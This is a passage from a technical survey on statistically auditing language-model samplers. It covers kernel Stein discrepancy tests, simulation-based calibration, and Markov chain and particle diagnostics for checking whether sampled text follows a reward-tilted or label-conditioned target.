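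The test performs better in the two-token example because half of all edits affect the first token. In longer sequences, edits to the first token are a small part of h, and the noise from all the other edits hides their contribution. An auditor who suspects a fault in how responses open can allow edits only to the first token, since any symmetric set of edits keeps the average of h at zero under the target. This restricted test would miss any fault that leaves the first token correctly distributed given the rest of the response.

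### The experiment with a language model

Baum and colleagues also tested text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The target was the model's output after the prompt "How are", restricted to continuations that reach a question mark within five tokens. This is an extreme case of a reward-tilted target, because all other continuations get zero weight. Its Z is the unknown probability that the model produces such a question. The sampler mixed outputs from this target with continuations of "Where is".

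The test received 50 outputs and used the wild bootstrap. It edited only the token before the question mark, by replacing it with one of the 16 most likely tokens at that point, inserting one of those tokens after it, or deleting it. Generation was also limited to the 16 most likely tokens at each step. The Stein test detected the mixture more often than maximum mean discrepancy did, even though maximum mean discrepancy used samples from the target. Allowing insertions and deletions as well as replacements helped when only a small share of the outputs came from the wrong prompt.

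This shows that the method can work on real model text without Z. It is still far from an audit of a deployed assistant, whose responses may be hundreds of tokens long and whose faults may be subtler than using a different prompt.

### The cost of editing long responses

Replacing each token in a 500-token response with every alternative from a 100,000-token vocabulary gives 50 million edited responses, each of which needs a new base probability and a new reward. Using 16 candidates per position reduces the number to 8,000, and allowing insertions roughly doubles it. Changing one token also changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so the auditor can reuse only the computation for the tokens before the edit. Even with that reuse, 8,000 edits require both the base model and the reward model to process about 2 million tokens each per output, or 100 million each for 50 outputs.

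That is feasible for many auditors. Testing 20 positions chosen in advance instead of all 500 would cut the number of edits to 320 per output. The 16 candidates must depend only on the text before the edited position, so that the edit is reversible. If the output's own token is not among the 16, the auditor has to skip that position.

Comparing the outputs with one another can take more compute than rescoring them. If each output has 8,000 neighbours, one pair requires 64 million combinations of edits, and 50 outputs form 1,225 pairs. A kernel built from numerical features avoids this. For each output, the auditor sums the weighted changes in the features over all edits to get a single vector, and h for a pair is the inner product of their vectors.

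The choice of g also matters more for long text. In most of the 12 cases, g(t) = √t gave more power than the Barker function. But if an output contains one very unlikely token, replacing it might make the response a million times more likely, and √t would give that single edit a weight of 1,000, while Barker weights never exceed 1.

### Isolated groups of responses

A second problem is that one edit almost never turns a refusal into an answer. More computing power does not solve this problem, which also defeats the single-token comparisons in identity testing. Changing "cannot" to "can't" inside a refusal leaves a plausible refusal, so the edit may get a weight near 1/2. Replacing the first word of the refusal with the first word of an answer produces incoherent text. If that text is a million times less likely than the refusal, the edit's weight is about one in a million. Nearly everything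 the test measures then comes from edits within refusals or within answers.

Those edits carry no information about how common refusals are. Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022) give the argument for discrete data in *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*. Suppose the target is w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2, where p1 covers refusals, p2 covers answers, and hardly any response is likely under both. For two refusals y and y′, the ratio of target probabilities is then almost exactly p1(y′)/p1(y), because w cancels just as Z does. So if the target refuses half the time and a sampler refuses 90% of the time, the discrepancy is still close to zero, provided the sampler's refusals follow p1 and its answers follow p2.

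*Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Liu, Duncan and Gandy, 2023) measured the effect on continuous data. The target was an equal mixture of two bell curves, and the sampler drew only from the left one. With 1,000 samples, the test rejected the sampler only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, once the centres were six standard deviations apart. The paper also proved that the number of samples needed for any useful power grows exponentially with the square of the separation.

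If no path of possible edits connects the groups, even unlimited data cannot help. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Fisher divergence, which is closely related to KSD and bounds it from above, can then be zero for two different distributions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this may apply to their GPT-2 test. Changing "Where is my pigeon?" to "Where is the cat?" by editing the end requires passing through "Where is my?" and "Where is the?", which a model limited to its 16 most likely tokens may be unable to produce.

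The same weakness makes KSD a poor guide for choosing outputs. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) describes an experiment that selected 300 of 3,000 points to keep the discrepancy low. About half came from each of two distant groups, although the groups had unequal weights in the target. A provider who filtered outputs by this score could improve the score while distorting the share of refusals.

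### Kernels that find nothing in common

A kernel that gives 1 to identical responses and 0 to all others works for two tokens. But two independent 100-token responses will almost never match, even after one edit to each, so h is zero for almost every pair and the auditor again has to wait for repeated responses. One of the kernels in Baum and colleagues' experiments counts matching positions but gives zero to any two sequences of different lengths. With edits allowed at any position, the test using this kernel detected the change in transition probabilities 24% of the time, compared with 91% for the kernel based on shared runs of symbols.

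No kernel was best in every case. When the target's symbols were independent but the sampler's depended on one another, the shared-runs kernel rejected the sampler at most 8% of the time with edits that included replacements, while the position-matching kernel rejected it up to 82% of the time with replacements alone. Matsubara and colleagues note that discrete data often have no natural kernel, and they propose a discrete Fisher divergence that needs none and whose computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs. But part of its formula depends on the sampler's own probabilities, so an auditor who has only outputs can use it to compare two candidate targets, such as two values of beta, but not to test one. The divergence also has the same difficulty with isolated groups.

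An embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text, is a natural source of features. It lets two answers with different wording count as similar, and the calculation still takes little compute. But a plain inner product of embeddings limits the test functions to weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (Huang and Niu, 2025) makes the equivalent point about linear kernels, which can miss departures that richer kernels detect. An embedding also doesn't help with isolated groups, because it changes how the test compares edits but not how much weight the target gives them.

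### Larger edits

Editing whole phrases could turn one fluent response into another without passing through muddled text. An auditor might, for example, swap stock opening phrases from a fixed list, which makes the edits automatically symmetric. Baum and colleagues tried replacing two symbols at once in the experiment on repetition and found a negligible gain at best. That target had no isolated groups, so the result is little evidence of whether larger edits would help with refusals.

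Linking all refusals to all answers leads to a sum that is about as hard to compute as Z. An edit that replaces any answer with one standard refusal is easy to apply, but because the neighbour relation is symmetric, that refusal then has every possible answer as a neighbour. T f for the refusal is therefore a sum over all possible answers. The auditor can estimate this sum by sampling answers from the base model, but the Stein test was meant to avoid such sampling.

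Liu, Duncan and Gandy instead apply random moves to the samples before testing them. The moves leave the target unchanged and are chosen to turn a wrong balance between groups into a local difference that KSD can detect. In one experiment, sets of 4,000 samples from a poorly tuned Markov chain clearly missed some of the target's groups. The ordinary test rejected none of ten such sets, while the best version of the new test rejected eight. The moves jump between the centres of the groups and adjust for the curvature around each one. Liu, Duncan and Gandy say the centres and curvature can be extremely hard to estimate in high dimensions, and text has no direct equivalent of either.

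For text, an auditor can use QAlign's move, which rewrites the end of a response with the base model and then accepts or rejects the result. If the outputs follow the target, one such step leaves their distribution unchanged, so the average change in any function f of the output is zero. Liu, Mackey and Oates's survey covers Stein operators built from Markov chains of this kind. In the two-token example, one step lowers the share of outputs starting with A from 0.500 to 0.447 when they are sampled token by token, while the target's share would stay at 0.342. Detecting the drop takes about 430 outputs with one attempted rewrite each, or about 85 if the auditor averages over many attempts per output.

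This test compares outputs before and after the move. Unlike single-token edits, the move can cross between isolated groups of outputs, but it rarely does if the base model rarely produces one of the groups. Suppose the base model refuses once in 10,000 responses, the target refuses half the time and the sampler refuses 90% of the time. Among 100,000 complete rewrites, the auditor would expect about nine accepted changes from refusal to answer and one in the other direction. That imbalance is enough to raise suspicion, but importance weighting with the same number of base-model draws would estimate the correct refusal rate directly. An auditor can use importance weighting to estimate the size of each large group and a Stein test with small edits to check the wording within it.

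### What the newest theory adds

Most recent work on KSD is for continuous data. The method in *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests* (2026), for example, builds on the gradient-based operator. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) shows, also for continuous data, that with standard kernels the discrepancy can shrink to zero while means and variances stay wrong. If the same holds for text, a small discrepancy would not guarantee that the average length of the samples is correct.

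Two results address problems that an auditor of text would also face. *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Martinez-Taboada, 2024) gives a test that the auditor can check after every output and stop at any time while still controlling the rate of false rejections, which would save money when the auditor pays for each output. Huang and Niu treat the case where the target has an unknown parameter. For example, a provider might advertise a reward-tilted target without stating beta, and the auditor would have to estimate beta from the same outputs being tested. Huang and Niu show that the ordinary wild bootstrap can give the wrong rate of false rejections here, and they correct it without any draws from the target. Their proofs assume differentiable densities, so the correction does not yet cover text.

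*Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) comes closest to the auditor's problem, in which every prompt has its own target and its own Z, and the auditor may have only one response to each of many prompts. Its statistic multiplies h for each pair of outputs by the similarity of the two prompts. It works on discrete data with unnormalised targets and does not require knowing how common each prompt is. With a rich enough measure of similarity between prompts, the statistic is zero only if the responses have the right distribution for almost every prompt. Opposite faults, such as too many refusals on medical questions and too few on legal ones, therefore do not cancel as they could if the results were simply added up over all prompts. However, the theorem assumes that the underlying discrepancy distinguishes a right distribution from a wrong one on a single prompt.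 That assumption fails if no chain of edits connects refusals with answers, and a service could then refuse too often on every prompt and still pass.

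## Can simulation-based calibration validate a text sampler?

All the tests so far work without exact draws from the target, but in one case such draws are easy to produce. When the target is the base model conditioned on a label, such as "one-star review", an auditor can generate the text first and the label afterwards. Simulation-based calibration uses draws made in this order to test a sampler. Statisticians developed it to check Bayesian inference software, and it needs some adjustment for text.

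### Ranking the original

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a distribution over an unknown parameter, and combines it with data to get a posterior, the distribution of the parameter given those data. Software usually approximates the posterior by sampling, and the exact posterior is rarely available for comparison. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, get around this by simulating cases with a known answer:

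1. Draw a parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that parameter.
3. Give the sampler only the data, and collect L draws from it.
4. Count how many draws are smaller than the original parameter. This count is the original's rank, from 0 to L.

If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally likely, and you can check this without computing the posterior. Drawing a parameter from the prior and then data from the parameter gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then a parameter from the posterior for those data. So, given the data, the original parameter is an exact draw from the posterior. An exact sampler's L draws come from the same distribution, so the original is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 places in the ordering.

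One simulation says almost nothing, because even an exact sampler will sometimes put the original last. The auditor repeats the procedure many times and plots a histogram of the ranks, whose shape hints at the fault:

- A slope means bias. If the sampler's draws are too low, the original tends to rank high.
- A hump in the middle means that the draws are too spread out, so the original rarely falls at either end.
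- A U shape means that the draws are too narrow, so the original often falls outside them.

Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per histogram bar. They also warn that a histogram can fail to show small faults. In one of their examples, with 1,000 simulations, every bar stayed within the expected range, but a cumulative plot of the same ranks showed slightly too many low ones.

### From parameters to text

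For text, the base model is the prior, the response is the parameter and the label is the data. The auditor draws a response from the base model, draws a label from a classifier's probabilities for that response, draws L responses from the sampler for that label, and ranks the original among them. The ranking can use any number computed from a response, such as its length. The original response is an exact draw from the target for its label, however long the response is, and producing the pair requires only one base-model response and one call to the classifier. Zhao and colleagues use the same method to get exact samples for training twist functions and for bounding Z.

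The two-token example fits this form if a classifier labels responses ending in B "good" with probability 1 and all others "good" with probability 1/4. These are the example's weights divided by 4.

| Response | Base probability | Chance of "good" | Target given "good" | Target given "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| AB | 0.05 | 1 | 0.105 | 0 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.357 |
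| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 0.526 | 0 |

The "good" column is the familiar target. A simulation produces that label 47.5% of the time.

Ranks are uniform for each prompt separately, so the auditor can use a new prompt for each simulation and pool the results. But the sampler must accept any label the simulation generates, so the auditor usually has to test a reference implementation.

### Ties and correlated draws

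The original method assumes that no two draws have the same value. This assumption fails for text whenever the statistic is a category, such as whether a response is a refusal. Suppose the auditor in the two-token example ranks responses by whether they end in B, takes one draw per label, and counts only strict inequalities. The original response then ranks above an exact sampler's draw 11% of the time instead of 50%, so the auditor wrongly rejects the sampler.

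Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by giving the original a random place among the draws it ties with, and prove that an exact sampler's ranks are then uniform. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) still treats ranks as inapplicable to discrete parameters and instead checks predicted probabilities against observed frequencies.

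The L draws must also be independent. Successive states of a Markov chain resemble one another, so they cluster on one side of the original. Ranks then pile up at both ends of the histogram, which makes a correct chain's distribution look too narrow. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only every k-th state, where k is the number of states divided by the effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would carry the same information). For a text sampler, running the whole procedure L times and taking one output from each run is simpler. This also avoids the dependence between particles in sequential Monte Carlo, which may share an opening.

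A chain should not start from the original response. The original is already an exact draw from the target, so if the chain preserves the target, every later state would be an exact draw too. The auditor would learn nothing about how long the chain takes to reach the target from an ordinary start.

### A sampler that ignores the label

Suppose the sampler ignores the label and returns ordinary base-model text, so it doesn't steer at all. Over all simulations, the originals are also ordinary base-model text. The original and the L draws are then L + 1 independent draws from the base model, so for any statistic that depends on the text alone, the ranks are exactly uniform and more simulations won't reveal the failure.

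The two-token example shows how the errors cancel. We rank responses by whether they end in B, with one sampler draw per label. When the label is "good", the original outranks the draw 66.6% of the time, because good responses end in B more often than base-model text does. When the label is "bad", it does so 35% of the time. The average, weighted by how often each label occurs, is 50%.

Token-by-token reweighting has the same problem, so the problem matters in practice. The method never adjusts the first token, so it starts with A 50% of the time for both "good" and "bad", when the correct rates are 34% and 64%. A test that ranks by the first token still passes it, even though the first token was the statistic that exposed the method most quickly when the auditor looked at the target alone.

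Modrák and colleagues note that several papers had concluded that simulation-based calibration could never detect a sampler that returns the prior, and they show that this limitation comes from the choice of statistic. A statistic may depend on the data as well as the parameter, which for text means the label as well as the response. The argument for uniform ranks still holds because the original response and the draws share a label.

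### Statistics that use the label

They recommend the likelihood by default, which for text is the classifier's probability of the drawn label given the response. A response ending in B ranks high when the label is "good" and low when it is "bad", so the errors add up instead of cancelling. In their experiment with two unknown means and three data points, a sampler that returned the prior passed on every statistic that didn't use the data, while the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a few simulations.

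The next table shows the share of simulations in which the original outranks a single sampler draw. For an exact sampler, this would be 50% in every case. The last column shows about how many simulations a test at the 5% level needs to reject the sampler 80% of the time.

| Sampler | Statistic | "Good" | "Bad" | Average | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, label ignored | Ends in B | 66.6% | 35.0% | 50.0% | No number is enough |
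| Base model, label ignored | Probability of the label | 66.6% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 77 |
| Token-by-token reweighting | Starts with A | 42.1% | 57.1% | 50.0% | No number is enough |
| Token-by-token reweighting | Probability of the label | 53.9% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 5,800 |
| Token-by-token reweighting | Density ratio | 57.9% | 57.1% | 57.5% | 350 |

The likelihood detects the first sampler's fault well but the second's poorly, because that fault lies mostly in the first token and the label depends only on the last. Modrák and colleagues also say that the likelihood is not a panacea. They describe a similar case from a user forum, in which an off-by-one error in a formula had distorted the prior and the likelihood was slow to reveal it.

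The density ratio in the last row is the target's probability of a response divided by the sampler's. Modrák and colleagues prove that a sampler passes with this statistic only if it is exact, apart from cases of probability zero. They call it impractical, since it requires the correct posterior density. For token-level guidance the obstacle is smaller than it sounds. The auditor can compute

p0(y|x) × P(label|y) / q(y|label)

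at every response, which is the density ratio except for a constant that depends on the label. The ranking only compares responses with the same label, so the missing constant cannot change the order. In the example, this statistic puts responses starting with B first for "good" and responses starting with A first for "bad". With many draws per label instead of one, about 115 simulations would be enough, at a greater total cost in sampler outputs.

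For methods that pick among candidates, q is intractable and the auditor has to guess which statistics will matter. Modrák and colleagues tested a sampler that ignored one data point out of 20. After 1,000 simulations, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy, but the likelihood of the ignored point exposed the fault fairly quickly. By analogy, when a label has several parts, such as polite, short and factual, an auditor should rank by the probability of each attribute separately, in case the sampler drops one. As with summaries of the outputs, no finite list of statistics rules out every fault, but Modrák and colleagues argue that the faults missed by a few well-chosen statistics are mostly contrived and unlikely to arise by accident.

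### When the reward is fixed

Most of the methods in question have a reward and no label. Dividing the weight by its largest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1,

exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/beta)

which can serve as the probability of a "good" label. The reward-tilted target is then the posterior given "good", as in the two-token example. But the service only ever generates for "good". A simulation that comes out "bad" tests the sampler on a task that nobody will give it.

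If the auditor drops those simulations, the procedure becomes plain rejection sampling, with the number above as the chance of keeping each base-model response. In the two-token example, this is the exact procedure from the first section, which takes about 2.1 draws per sample. Zhao and colleagues note in a footnote that rescaling the weight this way does not make the target easier to sample.

With exact samples for the one label that matters, the rank test becomes a direct comparison of two samples. Rank tests can similarly compare a service with a reference implementation. Using exact samples also solves the problem of the ignored label, because ranking by whether a response ends in B now detects the base model after about 70 exact samples, or roughly 145 base-model draws.

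Rejection sampling needs many draws when the tilt is strong. The expected number per exact sample is exp(r_max/beta)/Z. In the earlier example of 100 coin flips tilted from 50% to 70% heads, that is about 4 × 10^14, whereas importance weighting needed about 3,700 draws in total. Rejection needs so many more because it has to allow for the highest possible reward, 100 heads, which neither the base model nor the target will ever produce in practice. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling is exp(1/beta) draws, as it is for importance weighting, but with rejection it applies to each exact sample. Zhao and colleagues report that rejection could take hundreds of thousands of draws, even with a small model, when the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic.

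An auditor of a neural reward model may not know r_max. Setting it too low gives every response above the limit the same weight, which distorts the supposedly exact samples. A little distortion may be acceptable. Capping the coin example at 80 heads keeps the samples within 0.009 of the target in total variation distance and reduces the number of draws per sample to about 18 million, which is still far too many for text.

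### What an average over labels can hide

Keeping every label avoids wasting simulations through rejection, but the test then checks the sampler only on average over labels. If "good" comes up once in 10,000 simulations, an auditor who runs 1,000 of them will most likely never see it. A sampler that is exact for "bad" could therefore pass even if it is useless for "good".

Running more simulations does not fully solve this. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out that a fault in one region can always cancel against an equal and opposite fault elsewhere. They propose starting from the observed data. The sampler draws a parameter given those data, the auditor simulates further data from that parameter, and the sampler then runs on both datasets together. The parameter from the first run should have a uniform rank among the draws from the second. In one of their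 case studies, the ordinary test missed a fault confined to a small region even with many simulations, but this version found it.

For text, the sampler writes a response given the label "good", the classifier draws a second label for that response, and the sampler writes new responses given both labels. Two "good" labels are equivalent to halving beta with the same reward. The auditor doesn't need rejection sampling because the sampler generates the original responses. In the two-token example, about 230 simulations would detect token-by-token reweighting if the statistic is higher for responses starting with B after a second "good" and for those starting with A after a second "bad". A statistic based on the first token alone would again miss it.

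This variant checks whether the sampler is self-consistent, which a sampler with the wrong target can also be. Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the code implements the right model. A provider who exactly and consistently tilted a different base model would pass, because the originals would also come from that model. Ordinary simulation-based calibration might detect the substitution, since its originals come from the advertised model.

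### Measuring the error instead of ranking

Ranks can show that something is wrong but not how wrong it is. Domke (2021), in *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference*, uses the same simulations to estimate a distance. For each label, take the original response y and one sampler draw y′, and compute

d = log [p0(y|x) P(label|y) / q(y|label)] − log [p0(y′|x) P(label|y′) / q(y′|label)]

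The label's probability, which corresponds to Z, appears in both terms and cancels. The average of d is the symmetric KL divergence (the sum of the divergences in both directions), averaged over labels. Each simulation gives an independent value of d, so a confidence interval is easy to compute.

For token-by-token reweighting, the symmetric divergence is 0.103 nats given "good" and 0.084 given "bad", and Domke's diagnostic would converge to their weighted average, 0.093. The sampler that ignores the label sometimes answers "bad" with a response ending in B, which the target forbids, so its divergence is infinite and it cannot pass the diagnostic.

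Domke tried the diagnostic on five small statistical models, with 100 simulated data sets for each. One model's posterior is exactly a bell curve, so a method that fits bell curves can get it right, and the diagnostic showed a near-perfect fit. Like the rank test, the diagnostic measures average error over simulated data, which Domke explicitly distinguishes from the error on a particular data set. An auditor who can run rejection sampling can avoid the averaging by using only originals labelled "good".

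The larger difficulty is that the formula requires q, which again rules out most methods that choose among candidates, but Domke covers one family of them that includes soft best-of-n. For that method, the auditor combines the original response with n − 1 fresh base-model responses and takes the log of the sum of their label probabilities, then subtracts the same quantity for n fresh responses. The average difference is an upper bound on the symmetric divergence and requires no base-model log-probabilities. For soft best-of-10 in the two-token example, given "good", the bound is 0.053 nats and the true value is 0.007.

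### Published uses on language models

Nobody appears to have published a rank-based calibration test of language-model decoding. Zhao and colleagues come close with an infilling task. The base model writes 25 tokens and the last ten serve as the label, so the first 15 are an exact sample of text leading to that ending. They averaged KL divergences in both directions over 2,000 such endings to compare ways of training a sampler. This is closer to Domke's diagnostic than to a rank test, but it shows that the simulation step works on real model text.

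*PosteriorBench* (2026) also relies on reference samples. Its target is the base model restricted to responses that show some rare behaviour, and it compares a submitted sampler with 250 held-out references. The sampler must return q(y) for any response, and the benchmark evaluates both p0 and q on the references and on up to 128 of the sampler's own successful outputs. Domke's formula uses the same quantities, but averages over simulated labels instead of using a fixed target. The main limitation of both methods is that they need q(y).

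Other recent papers use similar terms for different things. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applied simulation-based calibration, with 999 simulations, to a statistical model of language models' choices. This tested the software that fitted the model, not how any text was generated. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), calibration means choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss of the outputs below a set level. A sampler can meet that standard even when it is far from its target.

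## What do repeated chains and particle counts reveal?

A sampler that runs a Markov chain or grows many particles leaves evidence beyond its final output. An auditor with the internal trace or a copy of the code can check whether separate runs agree and how much of the computation contributed to the answer. These checks don't need Z or exact draws from the target, but without them, most of the checks can't show whether the runs agree on the right distribution.

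### Comparing chains with one another

A single chain can look settled when it is only stuck. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, therefore recommended running several independent chains from widely spread starting points. Their method led to a statistic called R-hat, which compares how far apart the chains are with how much each one moves. The auditor chooses a number to track, such as the log-probability of the current response, and records it for N steps of each chain. Let W be the variance within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let V be the variance of the chains' means. Then

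R-hat = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + V) / W )

If the chains have all settled on one distribution, their means nearly coincide and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose instead that four long chains are stuck at log-probabilities of about −100, −102, −104 and −106, each with a within-chain variance of 1. The variance of the means is 6.67, so R-hat is √7.67, or about 2.8. But if all four chains were stuck at −100, R-hat would be 1.0.

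In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) describe the modern version of R-hat. It cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which exposes a chain that is still drifting. (In the example, this lowers R-hat to 2.6.) It also replaces each value with its rank among all the values, converted to the matching point on a bell curve, so that a few extreme values cannot inflate W and hide a disagreement. Finally, it repeats the calculation on each value's distance from the median and reports the larger result. This detects chains with the same centre but different spreads. When one of four simulated chains had a third of the others' variance, only the new R-hat detected the problem.

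Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and accepting the results only if R-hat is below 1.01. At that threshold, V can be at most about 2% of W, so each chain must be equivalent to about 50 independent draws. This effective sample size is N/(1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations), where the autocorrelations measure how strongly states one step apart, two steps apart and so on resemble each other.

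Chains that rewrite the ends of responses have trouble meeting this standard. In a 1,000-token response, Faria and Smith's QAlign rarely proposes a new first token. Even if it accepted every proposal, it would need about 2,000 steps per independent opening, so each chain would need about 100,000 steps to produce 50 independent openings.

### What to track and where to start

The auditor computes R-hat for one number at a time, so they have to choose several numbers to check. One option is the logarithm of the target probability, which they can use without knowing Z because log Z shifts every value equally and so doesn't affect R-hat. Others are the response's reward, its length, the coordinates of its embedding, and a 0 or 1 for whether it gives a particular final answer.

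R-hat depends on which quantity the auditor computes it for. Suppose a faulty chain for the two-token example redraws only the last token, and two of four chains start with A as the first token and two with B. Sequences from the A chains end in B 31% of the time, compared with 80% for the B chains. R-hat is about 1.2 for the reward but infinite for the first token, because that token differs between chains and never changes within one.

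If all four chains start with the same token, they agree on everything, and comparing them does not reveal the fault. When the starting points are base-model draws, this happens one time in eight. With real text, a similar failure can be almost certain. If the base model refuses once in 10,000 responses, four draws will almost always be answers, and the chains could agree perfectly without any of them having tried a refusal. The auditor should therefore supply deliberately different starting responses, such as a refusal, a short answer, a long answer, and answers with different conclusions. This usually requires a reference implementation, because a service is unlikely to let a caller choose the starting response.

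An auditor can't measure within-chain variance when a service returns one output per request and hides its chain. Sorting the outputs into four groups and calling them chains doesn't help, because independent outputs from any distribution will give an R-hat near 1. If the service lets callers set the number of steps, the auditor can compare outputs at two settings. A difference shows that the shorter run had not converged, but a match is weaker evidence of convergence because both runs may be stuck in the same way.

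### Many short chains

Graphics processors can run thousands of chains at once, but only for a short time each. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) show in *Nested R-hat* that R-hat can stay high for such short chains even after they have converged. In the version they analyse, R-hat is about 1.10 when each chain's draws are equivalent to five independent draws, however long the chain ran beforehand.

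The variance of a chain's mean comes partly from its starting point and partly from ordinary sampling noise. The starting point's contribution vanishes as the chain converges, while sampling noise remains in any short chain. Only the first indicates whether the chain has converged. Nested R-hat isolates it by starting all the chains in each group at the same point, running them independently, and comparing the groups' averages. Enlarging the groups shrinks the noise but leaves the effect of the starting point unchanged.

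The same comparison works with only the final state of each chain. After five steps of QAlign in the two-token example, the response begins with A 43% of the time in chains started at AA and 28% of the time in chains started at BB. About 150 chains from each start would be enough to detect the difference. An auditor could use this design on a service that accepts a starting response but hides the intermediate steps.

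### Chains that meet

R-hat has no direct interpretation as a distance. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, give a method that does bound the total variation distance. They start one chain L steps before another, then run the two together with shared random numbers until both are in exactly the same state. If τ is the first chain's step count at that moment, the distance between a chain's distribution after t steps and the distribution on which it eventually settles is at most the average of

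max(0, (τ − L − t)/L, rounded up to a whole number)

When L is large, this is the chance that the two chains have not met after the one that started later has taken t steps. The auditor estimates it by running many pairs.

Code that couples two chains must make each one, viewed alone, follow the original rule exactly. It must also give the chains a real chance of reaching the same state and keep them together once they do. QAlign is fairly easy to couple. The auditor makes both chains pick the same position as often as their lengths allow, and uses the same random number to accept or reject their proposals. If the text before that position is the same in both, both chains can propose the same new ending from the base model, and they meet when both accept it. The auditor must control the chain's code, but not the base model's internal random numbers.

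With this coupling and a long lag, the bound for the two-token example is 0.100 after five steps and 0.017 after ten. The true distances are 0.031 and 0.005, so the bound holds but is about three times too large. It is much less useful for long responses, because two chains whose 1,000-token responses have different first tokens cannot meet until they redraw that token, which QAlign rarely attempts.

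The estimate can also be too low when the target has isolated groups. Biswas and colleagues tested a target with two separate bell curves, starting both chains near the same one. With a lag of 1, the first 1,000 pairs all met quickly near the start, which made convergence look fast. Among 5,000 pairs, a few included a chain that crossed to the other curve before the pair met, and the estimated bound rose sharply. A lag of 18,000 gave consistent results with 1,000 pairs. In text, refusals and answers could form two such groups.

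### Agreement on the wrong distribution

R-hat, nested R-hat and couplings check whether chains agree with one another. Biswas and colleagues assume that the chain preserves the target, so if the code is wrong, their bound measures the distance to whatever distribution the code converges to instead of the distance to the target.

If a programmer mistakenly divides the reward by 2 × beta in the two-token chain's acceptance rule, a response ending in B counts twice as much as one ending in A, instead of four times as much. The chains still converge from any starting point, R-hat approaches 1 and coupled pairs meet, but the outputs are 0.170 from the target. QAlign without its length ratio would pass these checks for the same reason. Independent best-of-16 outputs arranged as chains would also pass. They have no autocorrelation, but they are 0.365 from the target.

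A wrong chain can have a better R-hat than a correct one. If the code ignores the reward and accepts every proposal, it samples from the base model, which is 0.332 from the target. Yet after five steps, its chains started at AA and BB differ by only 3 percentage points in how often the sampled sequence begins with A, compared with 15 points for the correct chain.

These diagnostics are therefore useful for link (a) only alongside a separate check of the acceptance rule. If the trace records the rewards and lengths, the auditor can recompute each acceptance probability and see whether it matches the formula for the claimed target.

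### Why no diagnostic works for every chain

Even the narrower question of whether a chain is close to its own limit has no efficient general answer. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) consider an auditor who has the chain's complete code, its starting state, and a correct upper bound on how long it takes to converge. The auditor must say whether the chain is close to its limit at step t or still far from it at step c × t, and any answer is acceptable if neither is true.

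They prove that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class statistical zero knowledge. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every problem in this class. If "close" means a total variation distance below 1/8 and "far" means one above 3/8, the proof applies when the guaranteed convergence time is more than about 14 times c × t. The result covers every possible diagnostic whose running time is polynomial in the size of the code and the two times.

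The auditor would not avoid this difficulty by running some copies for t steps and others up to the guaranteed time, then comparing the two sets of outputs. Deciding whether two programs have similar or very different output distributions is itself one of the hardest problems in that class.

If the chain must be close to its limiting distribution from every starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Without a useful bound on the convergence time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is harder still.

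These worst-case results rule out an efficient, general-purpose test that an auditor could apply to any provider's chain and trust when the chain passes. They do not show that any particular text chain is hard to check, and an auditor could still rely on a mathematical proof that a specific sampler converges quickly.

### Counting particles

Sequential Monte Carlo has its own effective sample size, computed from the particles' weights:

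ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when one particle holds all the weight. Tan, Walker and Everitt note in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) that it estimates N/(1 + D), where N is the number of particles and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the target is from the distribution that produced the particles. In the two-token example, D is 0.524, so 1,000 base-model draws have an effective sample size of about 656.

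Resampling equalizes the weights and returns the effective sample size (ESS) to its maximum, even if most of the particles are now copies. Because resampling creates copies, many implementations do it only when the ESS falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles. Tan and colleagues point out that repeated resampling without moving the particles leaves them all copies of one point. A text sampler keeps adding tokens, so its particles differ in their latest tokens but can share all the earlier ones.

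Ancestral diversity measures this loss. For each position in the text, the auditor counts how many particles have descendants in the final set. Even with equal weights, purely random resampling leaves all N particles descended from one ancestor after roughly 2N rounds. If eight particles were resampled at every token of a 100-token response, the final responses would typically be identical up to about the last 16 tokens. Unequal weights would make the collapse faster.

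The count shows how early a run settled on one opening, but a shared opening does not prove that the sampler is wrong. A sampler with perfect twists in its proposal returns exact draws regardless of ancestry.

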